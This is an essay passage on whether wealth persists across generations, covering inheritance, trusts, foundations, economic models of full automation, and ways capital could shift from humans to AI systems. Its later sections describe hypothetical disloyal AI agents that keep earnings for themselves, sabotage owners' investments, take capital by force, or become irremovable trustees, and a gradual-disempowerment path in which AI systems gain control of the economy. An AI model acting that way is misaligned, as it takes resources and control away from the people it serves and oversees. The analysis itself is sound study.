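Most older people hold on to their wealth. E4S's *Wealth and Inheritance* (2026), a Swiss white paper, finds that mean wealth drops by only about 15 per cent between retirement and death, or about 0.8 per cent a year if that period lasts 20 years. Gifts to other people account for the whole decline, and without them mean wealth would keep rising until death.

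Heirs are less careful with wealth. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (Nekoei and Seim, 2021) uses Swedish tax and wealth records to follow people who lost a parent between 2000 and 2004. It compares them with people of the same birth year and education level who lost a parent between 2008 and 2012, and so had not yet inherited.

One year after the death, the inheritance had made the average heir about 58,000 kronor ($6,700) richer, an increase of 10 per cent. After seven years, half of the money was gone. Relative to the comparison group's wealth, the increase had shrunk from 10 to 2.5 per cent, a fall of about 20 per cent a year. The inheritance would have doubled if the average heir had invested it in the same way as their existing wealth and spent none of it.

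Heirs spent about 70 per cent of the money they drew on each year on extra consumption, including cars. The other 30 per cent replaced earnings lost because some heirs worked less or stopped working. Grief and caring for relatives may explain up to a third of that fall in earnings. Some heirs also ran down their inheritance without selling anything, by saving less of their wages. Someone who used to save 10,000 kronor a year and stops after inheriting will have 70,000 kronor less after seven years than if they had kept saving. Heirs with no wages could not run down an inheritance by saving less and would have to sell assets.

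Among heirs who were in the richest 5 per cent before inheriting, or whose inheritance was among the largest 5 per cent, the effect on wealth was still intact after seven years. These rich heirs drew out about as much relative to their inheritance as ordinary heirs did, although Nekoei and Seim had expected that they might spend less. Their wealth lasted because they earned much higher returns, mainly from holding more shares and property, while ordinary heirs kept more in bank accounts.

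Returns were unusually high in those years, so this result may not hold in others. Heirs drew on extra resources worth 13 to 16 per cent of their inheritance each year. If returns had been 5 per cent, an heir who took out 13 per cent would have lost about 8 per cent of the inheritance in the first year. Seven years is also too short to show whether a fortune will survive for several generations.

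Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström (2018), in *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, studied 475,000 Swedish heirs of people who died in 2002–04. They found that inheritances immediately reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth by about 7 per cent, but the reduction was only 4 per cent after allowing for changes in heirs' behaviour. As in Denmark, poorer heirs received less money but gained more relative to what they already had.

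Elinder and colleagues suggest that poorer heirs spent more of their inheritance. Nekoei and Seim explain the pattern by differences in returns, and their account carries more weight because they measured spending and returns separately. They also found that the equalising effect disappeared within a decade. The share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent of heirs fell by about a percentage point after they inherited, then returned to its previous level.

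Heirs' spending can lower the human share of capital if non-human owners spend less. French figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Inheritances in France amount to about 15 per cent of national income a year, so if private wealth is worth six years of income, about 2.5 per cent of wealth passes to heirs each year. If half of that went to heirs who eventually spent it all, human owners would lose about 1.25 per cent of their wealth a year, before counting anyone's saving. If other owners earned the same returns and had no such loss, this spending alone would take about 370 years to reduce the human share from 99 per cent to 50 per cent.

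### Estate taxes

An estate tax takes part of a fortune each time its owner dies. The American rate is 40 per cent, but in 2023 it applied only above $12.92 million per person, or $25.84 million for a married couple. A couple with $20 million would have owed nothing, while a couple with $100 million would have owed just under $30 million, equivalent to 1.2 per cent of the fortune a year over a 30-year generation.

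Sweden's inheritance tax, which the government abolished at the end of 2004, reached much further down the wealth distribution than the US estate tax. It covered about 34 per cent of estates, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the United States. Heirs paid 10 to 30 per cent on anything above 70,000 kronor, with lower valuations for assets such as family firms.

Elinder and colleagues found that Sweden's inheritance tax made wealth less equal at first. Poorer heirs paid less in kronor but a larger share of their wealth, so the tax weakened the equalising effect of inheritance. Distributing the revenue equally would have reversed the increase in inequality.

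Nekoei and Seim argue that only the tax on rich heirs affects wealth inequality in the long run, because most other heirs would soon have used up the money anyway. By this reasoning, the narrow American tax and the broad Swedish one would have had similar long-term effects. This conclusion depends on rich heirs still earning high enough returns to keep their inheritances intact.

Much higher British inheritance tax rates did not weaken the persistence of surname wealth in Clark and Cummins's data, but Bond and Morton found that peers left less wealth after the 1920 increase. Both results could be true if the tax shrank most large fortunes by a similar proportion, without much changing which families were richer.

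Estate tax goes to a state that people control, so it changes the human share only if it changes how much people spend. If a government takes $30 million that heirs would have kept invested and pays it to pensioners who spend it on food and holidays, people end up with $30 million less capital. If the government puts the money into a public investment fund, people own as much as before. Taxing small inheritances has less effect on the human share because the heirs would probably have spent much of the money anyway.

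### Dynasty trusts

A dynasty trust combines some of the protections of strict settlement with a way to avoid estate tax. The founder gives assets to a trustee, who manages them and makes payments to the founder's descendants. Because the descendants do not own the assets, they cannot sell them, and the assets are not part of their taxable estates.

For centuries, the Rule Against Perpetuities limited how long trusts could last. Broadly, a trust had to end within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when it began. If a woman set up a trust in 1980 and her youngest grandchild, born earlier that year, died in 2065, the trust could last until 2086. The rule was meant to keep property available for sale and to limit the power of dead owners over the living.

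South Dakota abolished its version of the rule in 1983, apparently to help a gold-mining company. According to Kraning, in *Trust the Process*, this had almost no effect on the state's trust business at first, because families elsewhere could already avoid estate tax by leaving each generation only a right to income for life. In 1986, Congress closed that loophole with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but exempted a fixed amount per person. A trust within the exemption could avoid the tax for as long as state law allowed it to last, which gave families a reason to choose a state with no time limit.

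Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, used reports from banks and other institutional trustees to federal regulators to compare changes in trust assets between states that abolished the rule against perpetuities and states that kept it. On average, abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 per cent, and its average trust account by about $200,000. This implied that about $100 billion, around a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports, had moved by 2003 to the 17 states in the data that had abolished the rule.

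Taxes seem to have mattered more to these families than control over distant descendants. States that abolished the rule against perpetuities attracted money only if they did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. In a typical case, the first people to benefit from abolition would be the founder's great-great-grandchildren. Only three states had abolished the rule before the 1986 reform, according to a later summary, *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2008).

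The $100 billion probably understates demand. It omits trustees outside federally regulated banking, as a post co-written by one of the researchers on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out. But the figure measures where families put their money, which is little evidence of whether it will last longer there. Someone who moves a $10 million trust from New York to South Dakota adds $10 million to South Dakota's total without becoming any richer.

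Long-lasting trusts have since become much more widely available. Cronan counted 12 states with no time limit in 2023 and only five that still had the traditional rule. Texas now allows trusts to last 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2025* (2025). Minnesota has allowed 500 years since August 2025, according to Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*.

South Dakota's trust companies held $104 billion in 2011 and $607 billion in 2021. Dakota Free Press' *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts* (2025) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the total reached $814 billion at the end of 2024. The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) counted 114 trust companies, 45 of them private. Not all of this money is in perpetual trusts, and some belongs to foreigners attracted by the state's secrecy laws. The total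 is only about half a per cent of American household wealth.

A trust can save a large amount of tax on the assets inside it. If heirs paid 40 per cent tax at each of three transfers, they would keep 22 per cent of the original assets and their growth, while a trust would keep all of it. The difference is worth about 1.7 per cent a year, although a trustee's fee of 1 per cent a year would use up more than half of the saving. The exemption alone protects only a small part of the largest fortunes. For a couple with $1 billion, the 2023 exemption covered less than 3 per cent, though assets inside the trust can grow far beyond the original amount. One common way to increase them is for the trust to buy life insurance on the founders, since the payout also escapes estate tax.

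Modern trusts are more flexible than entailed estates. South Dakota has made it easier to change a trust's terms, and since 2007 it has let trustees move assets from an old trust to a new one. A family can therefore stop its heirs from spending the capital without keeping the same farms or shares for centuries. No perpetual trust created in response to the 1986 reform is old enough to show how well this works over several generations.

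Dynasty trusts could raise or lower the human share of capital. By limiting how much heirs spend, they could keep more capital under human ownership. But they also separate the people who benefit from the people who make decisions. If an AI system came to manage a trust and no beneficiary, court or human trustee could replace it, humans would still hold title to the assets but would no longer control them. A trust that kept all its income would preserve the human share by title but give its beneficiaries almost nothing to live on.

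### Charitable foundations

A foundation can last indefinitely, has no heirs to divide its assets and pays no estate tax. But American law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year, while British charities face no fixed percentage.

A foundation that pays out 5 per cent a year can keep its share of wealth only if its returns are high enough. To keep up with American household wealth between 1986 and 2018 without new donations, it would have needed to earn 10.7 per cent a year, slightly less than Arnott and colleagues' portfolio of shares and bonds earned over a similar period. At a return of 7 per cent, it would have fallen behind by 3.7 per cent a year and lost half its share in about 19 years. A foundation can also lose its wealth to confiscation even though it has no heirs, as the seizures of Church endowments showed.

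A donation to a foundation leaves the human share of capital unchanged as long as people control the foundation. The foundation's later grants reduce that share if they pay for consumption, such as meals or medical care, and non-human owners spend at a lower rate. Grants that buy lasting assets for people, such as homes or shares in a community fund, only change which humans own the capital.

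## Economic models of ownership when AI does the work

Entails and trusts let rich families keep control of land and shares after the founder's death, but not of the people whose work made those assets valuable. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano built an argument on this limit. He began with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. If every owner reinvested everything, someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources would keep that share indefinitely. If some owners spent part of their resources, the most patient owners would gradually acquire nearly everything.

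Christiano thinks that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, mainly because people have always been the most important resource. Even very wealthy people cannot really control the next generation. Slaveholders came closest to owning people, but emancipation ended their claim.

If machine intelligence pushed wages below subsistence, most value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas. Whoever produces these can usually own them. The naive model might then become roughly accurate, and shares of wealth could become fixed soon after human-level AI arrived. Christiano called this plausible but "very far from certain", and added that much of the influence might pass to machines with alien values during the transition.

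### When capital replaces labour

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion through the economics of capital and wages. They begin with the fact that capital and labour have usually complemented each other. Ten carpenters gain a lot from their tenth hammer and very little from their thirtieth. So when rich people accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, while workers become more valuable and their wages rise.

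The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. As capital accumulates, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They conclude that accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself.

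They expect full automation to end this correction. Robots can build, repair and operate other robots, so an extra one stays useful however many there are. Owners can then keep accumulating capital without driving down their own returns or raising anyone's wages.

Inequality would level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, had no wealth shocks, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, far above the highest national figure on record, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect rich people to keep saving a larger share of their income and earning higher returns, so the gap would widen indefinitely.

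Returns differ partly because investors have unequal access to assets. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and ordinary savers can rarely buy into a private AI company. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Like a British squire's farmland, it could remain useful while other people's assets grow much faster.

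New founders have limited the advantage of old money by keeping part of the gains from fast-growing firms. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI systems start the firms and investors own those systems.

### A model with two owners

The simplest version of the argument assumes that output is proportional to capital, so twice as many machines produce twice as much. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives almost the same result from a model of tasks. Some tasks, probably including energy production, are bottlenecks, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of them. If computers can do every task and computing power grows without limit, firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks. Output then grows in proportion to computing power, and human work adds only a bounded amount.

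Let *r* be the yearly income from each dollar of capital, after replacing worn-out machines, and let *s* be the fraction of that income an owner saves. Without wages, the owner's capital grows at *s* × *r* a year. If two owners differ only in their saving rates, the growth gap between them is

γ = (s₂ − s₁) × *r*.

Suppose one group of owners holds 99 per cent of all capital and saves half its income, while another holds 1 per cent and saves 70 per cent.

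| Return on capital | Growth of larger group's capital | Growth of thriftier group's capital | Growth gap | Years until the larger group's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1% | 460 |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 4% | 115 |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 10% | 46 |

In each case, the economy doubles about 18 times before the larger group's share reaches one half. A higher return shortens the time this takes but does not change the loss per doubling.

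That result depends on people spending a fixed fraction of their income. If the two groups instead spend 2.5 and 1.5 per cent of their wealth each year, the gap is 1 percentage point whatever the return on capital, so the fall takes 460 years even when capital earns 50 per cent a year.

If people's spending stays fixed in dollars, a high return keeps bigger spenders from falling as far behind. Take two people with $1 million each, one spending $25,000 a year and the other $15,000. With a 5 per cent return, the bigger spender's wealth eventually settles at 71 per cent of the other's. With a 50 per cent return, it settles at 98 per cent. Rich people today tend to save a larger fraction of their income than poor people, which suggests that spending would rise more slowly than income in a very fast-growing economy. If so, the table's lower rows overstate how fast the larger group would lose ground.

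Owners who save equally can end up with different amounts of wealth if they take different risks. Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule, a formula for investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a repeated bet that wins the amount staked 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of one's wealth each round. Wealth then grows by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. It grows by 0.9 per cent a round for someone who stakes 5 per cent, and shrinks by 3.4 per cent for someone who stakes half. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

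*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models saving rates that vary by source of income, and examines when saving within the automated part of the economy is enough to keep financing it. Past that point, owners no longer need workers' savings to pay for new machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds random gains and losses to individual fortunes, building on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo that links automation to a gap between returns and growth.

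### Inheritance and trusts

Most people now build up capital by saving from their wages and spend it in retirement. Until then, that capital gives younger workers better equipment and raises their wages, so they can save in turn. Trammell and Patel expect this cycle to fail under full automation. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on, while knowledge, culture and genes would matter much less.

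Trammell and Patel expect rich families to look for stronger ways to bind their descendants, such as dynasty trusts, because heirs without wages could not rebuild a wasted fortune.

They also expect foundations to gain, and think the American minimum payout of 5 per cent will become "close to meaningless" when returns are many times higher. That is true of a foundation's absolute size but not of its share of wealth. At a return of 30 per cent, a foundation that pays out 5 per cent of its assets grows by 25 per cent a year, while an owner who spends 1 per cent grows by 29 per cent, so the foundation's wealth relative to the owner's halves in about 17 years.

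### Whether wages keep some of their importance

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the labour share will fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this could happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans have a comparative advantage, or if capital kept accumulating without limit until capital income dwarfed wages.

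The second route requires the return on the next machine always to exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. If AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want 3 per cent, the next chip must always produce at least 33 per cent of its cost a year. Once the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital receives 70 or 80 per cent of income. Albrecht calls a zero labour share a "knife-edge", and reports that Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, reaches basically the same conclusion.

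The 30 per cent depreciation may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Chips lose value largely because better ones become available for the same money, so their owners can replace the lost capacity more cheaply. But Albrecht's broader point still holds, because a shortage of land or energy could push returns below the hurdle.

In his middle scenario, workers could still acquire capital. If capital earns 5 per cent, wages make up two-thirds of income and workers save a tenth of their wages, their saving adds about 1 per cent to the capital stock each year. If capital instead earns 20 per cent and wages fall to 30 per cent of income, the same saving rate adds about 0.9 per cent. Workers' saving would dilute old fortunes nearly as much per year as before, but much less per doubling of the economy if growth were several times faster.

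Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit, which Albrecht questions, and so gets a labour share of zero. In his model, no one earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁷. All the world's computers now perform about 10²¹, but if they reached 10³⁰, wages could be at most 0.8 per cent of income.

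Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than before AI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for scarce resources such as land.

A high labour share could also survive because people want some things from other people. Trammell's later essay for Forethought makes the best case for this before rejecting it. He measures a consumer's satisfaction from machine-made goods, *K*, and human-made goods, *L*, as

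*u* = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but people get tired of them as they become plentiful. If *L* stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9 per cent when *K* is 1 to 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

Trammell thinks this won't happen, because the formula holds the range of machine-made goods fixed, while companies keep inventing new ones. American soda sales have grown enormously since 1940, but the original Coca-Cola's share has dropped from over 50 per cent to under 20 because drinkers had many new alternatives. Human performances also take time, and as machine-made alternatives improve, people give up more for each hour they spend at a concert.

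Imas is more optimistic in *What will be scarce?* about what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care, hospitality and crafts. Rich households already spend disproportionately on services such as in-person dining. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid more for an art print when it was the only copy, by 44 per cent if it was human-made and 21 per cent if it was AI-made. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but expects it to stay substantial. In a reply on Imas's site, Trammell argued that advanced AI would do more than make existing goods cheaper and people richer. The art experiment cannot settle this, because it measures present tastes, not reactions to products yet to be invented.

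A large relational sector would preserve a way for individuals to acquire capital, but it would do much less for humanity as a whole, because the wages come from whoever buys the service. If a singer's listeners are all human, for example, their payments don't change the human-owned share of capital.

### Whether property rights would last

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their premises but objects to the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that humans remain the main owners of capital, that people can still make sensible decisions when machines greatly outthink them, and that legal claims hold at any scale, even for ownership of galaxies. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a human property claim against superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea. He also quotes Krier's more general warning that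 such long-range forecasts rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result.

Trammell and Patel argue that democracy, at least, could survive the loss of workers' bargaining power. They think power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread that destructive ability widely. In a comment on their essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government might also respond to dangerous citizens by controlling them more tightly.

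Zvi's objection has some historical support. Governments have confiscated private fortunes even when they needed their people's work. A model in which shares stay fixed for centuries therefore assumes that property will be much safer than it has been.

### Taxes for an automated economy

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They admit that it would do more economic harm than a capital tax would today, because saving would drive growth and the tax would discourage it. They still consider the tax essentially the only way to stop wealth inequality from becoming extreme.

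International coordination matters because owners can move capital simply by putting new investment elsewhere. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The holdings in the second country would grow to twice those in the first in most of a decade if capital earns 5 per cent, but in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent.

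Albrecht raises a different problem, which even a worldwide tax would not solve. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax and the government takes half of capital income, savers will invest only where capital earns 10 per cent before tax. They then fund fewer machines, workers become less productive and wages fall. This objection matters much less once hardly anyone lives on wages, but it applies throughout the transition.

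Several alternatives would work differently:

- **Inheritance taxes.** Trammell and Patel would tax large bequests and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave is money they had expected to spend themselves, so the tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes. Zvi doubts that it would raise much if medicine stopped the rich from dying.
- **Consumption taxes.** The economist Tom Holden prefers these because they do not penalise saving. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, would be efficient in a simple model of capital-driven growth, but point out that capital would still become completely concentrated.
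- **Taxes on land and other natural resources.** These cannot drive the resources abroad, but the income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of the total, which limits the revenue.
- **Spending rules.** A minimum spending rate would stop the thriftiest owners from outgrowing everyone else. A maximum rate for poorer people would stop them from using up capital they could never replace.
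- **Public ownership.** Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. Brookings describes proposals for public wealth funds and broad share ownership, along with taxes on companies' AI use.

A minimum spending rate that applied only to people would lower the human-owned share of capital, whereas a public fund that kept reinvesting could raise it. Zvi complains that consumption taxes would fall on humans and miss AI systems. A tax on all capital would raise the human share if the government gave the revenue to people and they saved it. Suppose people and non-human owners each hold $50 million and the tax rate is 2 per cent. People would end up with $51 million and the other owners with $49 million, enough to offset the other owners' capital growing about 4 percentage points faster that year.

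### Causes of decline in the models

Rising wages diluted some old fortunes and gave newcomers money to save. Full automation removes both effects and makes heirs' abilities less important. Trammell and Patel assume that people with the same budget for investment advice can buy equally good advice from AI, so a foolish heir who follows it earns as much as a clever one. Much of the regression to the mean in family wealth should then disappear, including the part caused by children having less talent or career luck than their parents.

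The loss of human founders may matter even more for the largest fortunes. Gomez found that much of the rise in the top American wealth share came from newcomers replacing those already at the top. If existing investors owned every new company from the start, most of that turnover would end.

In these models, differences in spending still make owners' wealth diverge, and the two-owner example shows that this could happen much faster than in the past. Risk also remains, because AI advisers cannot make a risky investment safe or decide how much risk a family is willing to take. The effect of taxes could range from negligible to overwhelming, depending on who controls the state.

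Most of these models also assume that people own all the capital, so they describe only how people divide it. Trammell and Patel treat AI entrepreneurs as property, and Restrepo counts the income from computing power as belonging to society. Kulveit instead predicts that AI systems will end up owning the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. The two-owner formula also applies if the thriftier owner is not human.

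## Ways capital could pass from humans to AI systems

AI systems that save more of their income than people do could accumulate capital faster than people only if they had some to start with. They could get it by gaining the legal right to own property, by withholding part of what they produce for human owners, or by taking it by force. They could also come to control capital that people still own on paper. The history of human elites offers rough parallels to all of these, but researchers have measured rates for only some.

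### Legal ownership at the end of 2026

Under American law, an AI system cannot own property. An agent with the password to a bank account or the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet may be able to spend the money, but the money still belongs to a person or an organisation. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, although it cannot own the shop.

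Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, these laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and that bills were pending in five other states in June. By November, at least four states had a ban, according to Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026).

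An Ohio bill would prohibit AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property of any kind, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill as introduced. Any property associated with an AI system would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills for having no expiry date, because the science of AI consciousness is unsettled. But a later legislature could repeal any of them by an ordinary vote, so they are weak protection over the decades that a forecast of the human share has to cover.

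An AI system could get many of an owner's powers by running a company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. However, Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software governs through a "consensus algorithm", and a 2023 essay in *Science* argued that the law in several states does not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

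John Nay, who co-wrote that essay, now wants Delaware to create a legal form for such companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, that an AI agent would manage from day to day. At the agent's direction, the AIC could buy and sell property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the pilot scheme would end after 30 months. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the scheme and Nay heads the firm building it.

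An AIC would still have an owner. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), gives each AIC a single "member" with the right to its profits. The member must be a person or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But the definition of a member does not exclude an ordinary company that belongs to an AIC. Unless some other rule prevented it, two AICs could each own an ordinary company that owned the other AIC, leaving no human among the owners.

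The plan is far from becoming law. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan in October. For now, legal ownership by AI systems does not reduce the human share of capital.

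### The dispute over AI property rights

Arbel and colleagues propose a permanent version of the AI-run company, which they call an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it, and every contract or payment would need the A-corp's digital certificate, so a court could always trace an action to a human owner.

Some argue that fining owners will not be enough to control AI agents that work for long periods without supervision. If the agents running an A-corp, a company run by AI, broke the law, a court could also take the assets they needed for their goals. The threat of losing those assets would deter any AI system that reliably pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious.

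They also argue that letting AI systems hold assets lawfully would improve safety, a subject Salib and Goldstein took up earlier in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI system with its own goals will seek resources whether or not the law allows it. If it can build up assets lawfully, it has less to gain from theft or rebellion, and courts can see what it holds. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop an AI system that attacked the legal order.

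This argument works only if the agents can use some of the assets for their own purposes, but a human owner could take everything out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues accept this, but suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its agents a "salary" by letting them spend part of its money on their own goals. People would then still legally own all the A-corp's assets but control fewer of them.

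Some supporters of AI ownership instead argue on moral grounds that sophisticated AI agents deserve a say in the future, much as human children do, so a falling human share of capital is not necessarily a loss. They add that people act as individuals, not as a class. For example, many aristocrats made money from industry even as the aristocracy declined.

Hoel and Aguirre reject both kinds of argument. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would lack the single, lasting self that personhood requires. They also think that almost any right given to AI, including the right to run companies without people, would disempower humans step by step. They want the law to require human control of AI systems, while Arbel and colleagues would require only human ownership.

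Another objection is that people harmed by AI entities might not be fully compensated. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca, who points out that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. An owner could therefore split a $1 million business into 1,000 entities with $1,000 each. If one of them caused $50,000 of damage, the victim might recover only $1,000. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

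Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps might leave AI systems controlling much of the economy, but argue that the gains from automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and distribute the revenue. Such a tax would support the human share as long as people still controlled the government, but it is a weaker safeguard than keeping the assets under human control from the start.

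The nearest historical counterparts are groups that gained the legal right to own property, such as freed slaves in the United States and married women in England. Their gains reduced the share of earlier owners, but the studies of elite persistence do not measure by how much. Both groups could build wealth only by saving their earnings or receiving gifts and inheritances, whereas an AI system might be able to copy itself and earn many incomes at once.

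### Value that owners fail to capture

The essay that bases its forecast on the British aristocracy predicts that AI agents will build up capital even if people begin with all of it. One reason is that nobody can buy a share of the whole economy. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, but in an economic upheaval, most growth comes from firms too new to be on it.

Even now, no fund owns part of every start-up in Silicon Valley. A saver may own a little of some of them through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund, but intermediaries take fees. The best new firms may also need little outside money, since a founder who builds one factory and pays for the next from its profits never has to sell shares.

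The essay also argues that owners cannot charge AI agents the full value of the capital they lend, because they do not know how much each agent could earn with it. Suppose people rent machines to 100 AI agents. Half the agents can earn $30,000 a year with a machine and half can earn $20,000, but the owners cannot tell which are which. At a rent of $30,000, only the better 50 agents would pay, and the owners would collect $1.5 million. At $20,000, all 100 would pay, and the owners would collect $2 million. The lower rent is more profitable, but it leaves each of the better agents with $10,000. Together, they keep a fifth of everything the machines earn.

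Medieval landlords had less of this problem because they knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set rents that took nearly all of a tenant's surplus. When industry arrived, a manufacturer knew much better than the landowner how profitable a factory on a given site would be, and could keep the profit that the landowner didn't know to charge for.

The effect on the human share depends on how much value leaks. Let ℓ be the fraction of the growth in people's capital that ends up with AI systems instead. If people and AI systems are otherwise equally good at making their capital grow, then a 1 per cent rise in total capital raises human capital by only (1 − ℓ) per cent. Starting from 100 per cent, the human share is therefore

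*h* = (K₀/K)^ℓ,

where K₀ is total capital at the start and K is total capital now. The share halves after 1/ℓ doublings of total capital.

| Fraction that leaks (ℓ) | Doublings until the human share is 50% | Years if capital grows by 3% a year | Years if capital grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 2,300 | about 260 |
| 10% | 10 | about 230 | 26 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 5 |

As the essay argues, any steady leak of capital to AI systems eventually removes most of the human share, and faster growth brings this forward. But a 1 per cent leak would take a very long time to matter unless AI systems also earned higher returns or spent less than people. The essay's guess that existing owners capture less than half of new wealth does not by itself imply a rapid fall in the human share, because the rest goes to newcomers of all kinds, and most newcomers have been human.

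Aligned AI agents, meaning ones that pursue what their owners want, could prevent much of the transfer of capital from humans to AI systems. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that superhuman AI could invest people's income for them, unless misaligned systems sabotaged the work. Owners would not need to understand a new industry to invest in it, like aristocrats with their own industrialists working faithfully to enrich them. In the machine-rental example, aligned agents would reveal how much they could earn and hand over the earnings.

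This reply holds only if aligned agents are about as capable as other agents. If aligned agents earned 8 per cent a year for people, disloyal agents earned 10 per cent for themselves, and both people and disloyal agents spent the same share of their wealth, the disloyal agents' capital would grow 2 percentage points a year faster. Aligned agents would also need access to new firms, since good advice does not help an investor if the founder refuses their money.

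Leaks like this one have been measured for past elites. New kinds of capital reduced British landowners' share by less than 1 per cent a year before 1914, and Gomez found that newcomers added 2.3 points a year to the growth of the top American wealth share. Both rates measure how fast human founders overtook existing owners. No comparable figure exists for AI agents, whose earnings legally belong to the people or companies that deploy them.

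### Control without title

People could also lose control of capital without losing ownership of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system planned it. They think the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If AI systems did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

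Competition would then push owners to give up control. A company whose managers approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI systems choose suppliers and investments on their own. Eventually the decisions could become too numerous and complex for anyone to check. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves".

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich or even get richer, but almost all economic activity comes to serve AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

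Politics might not correct this. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make them wealthier.

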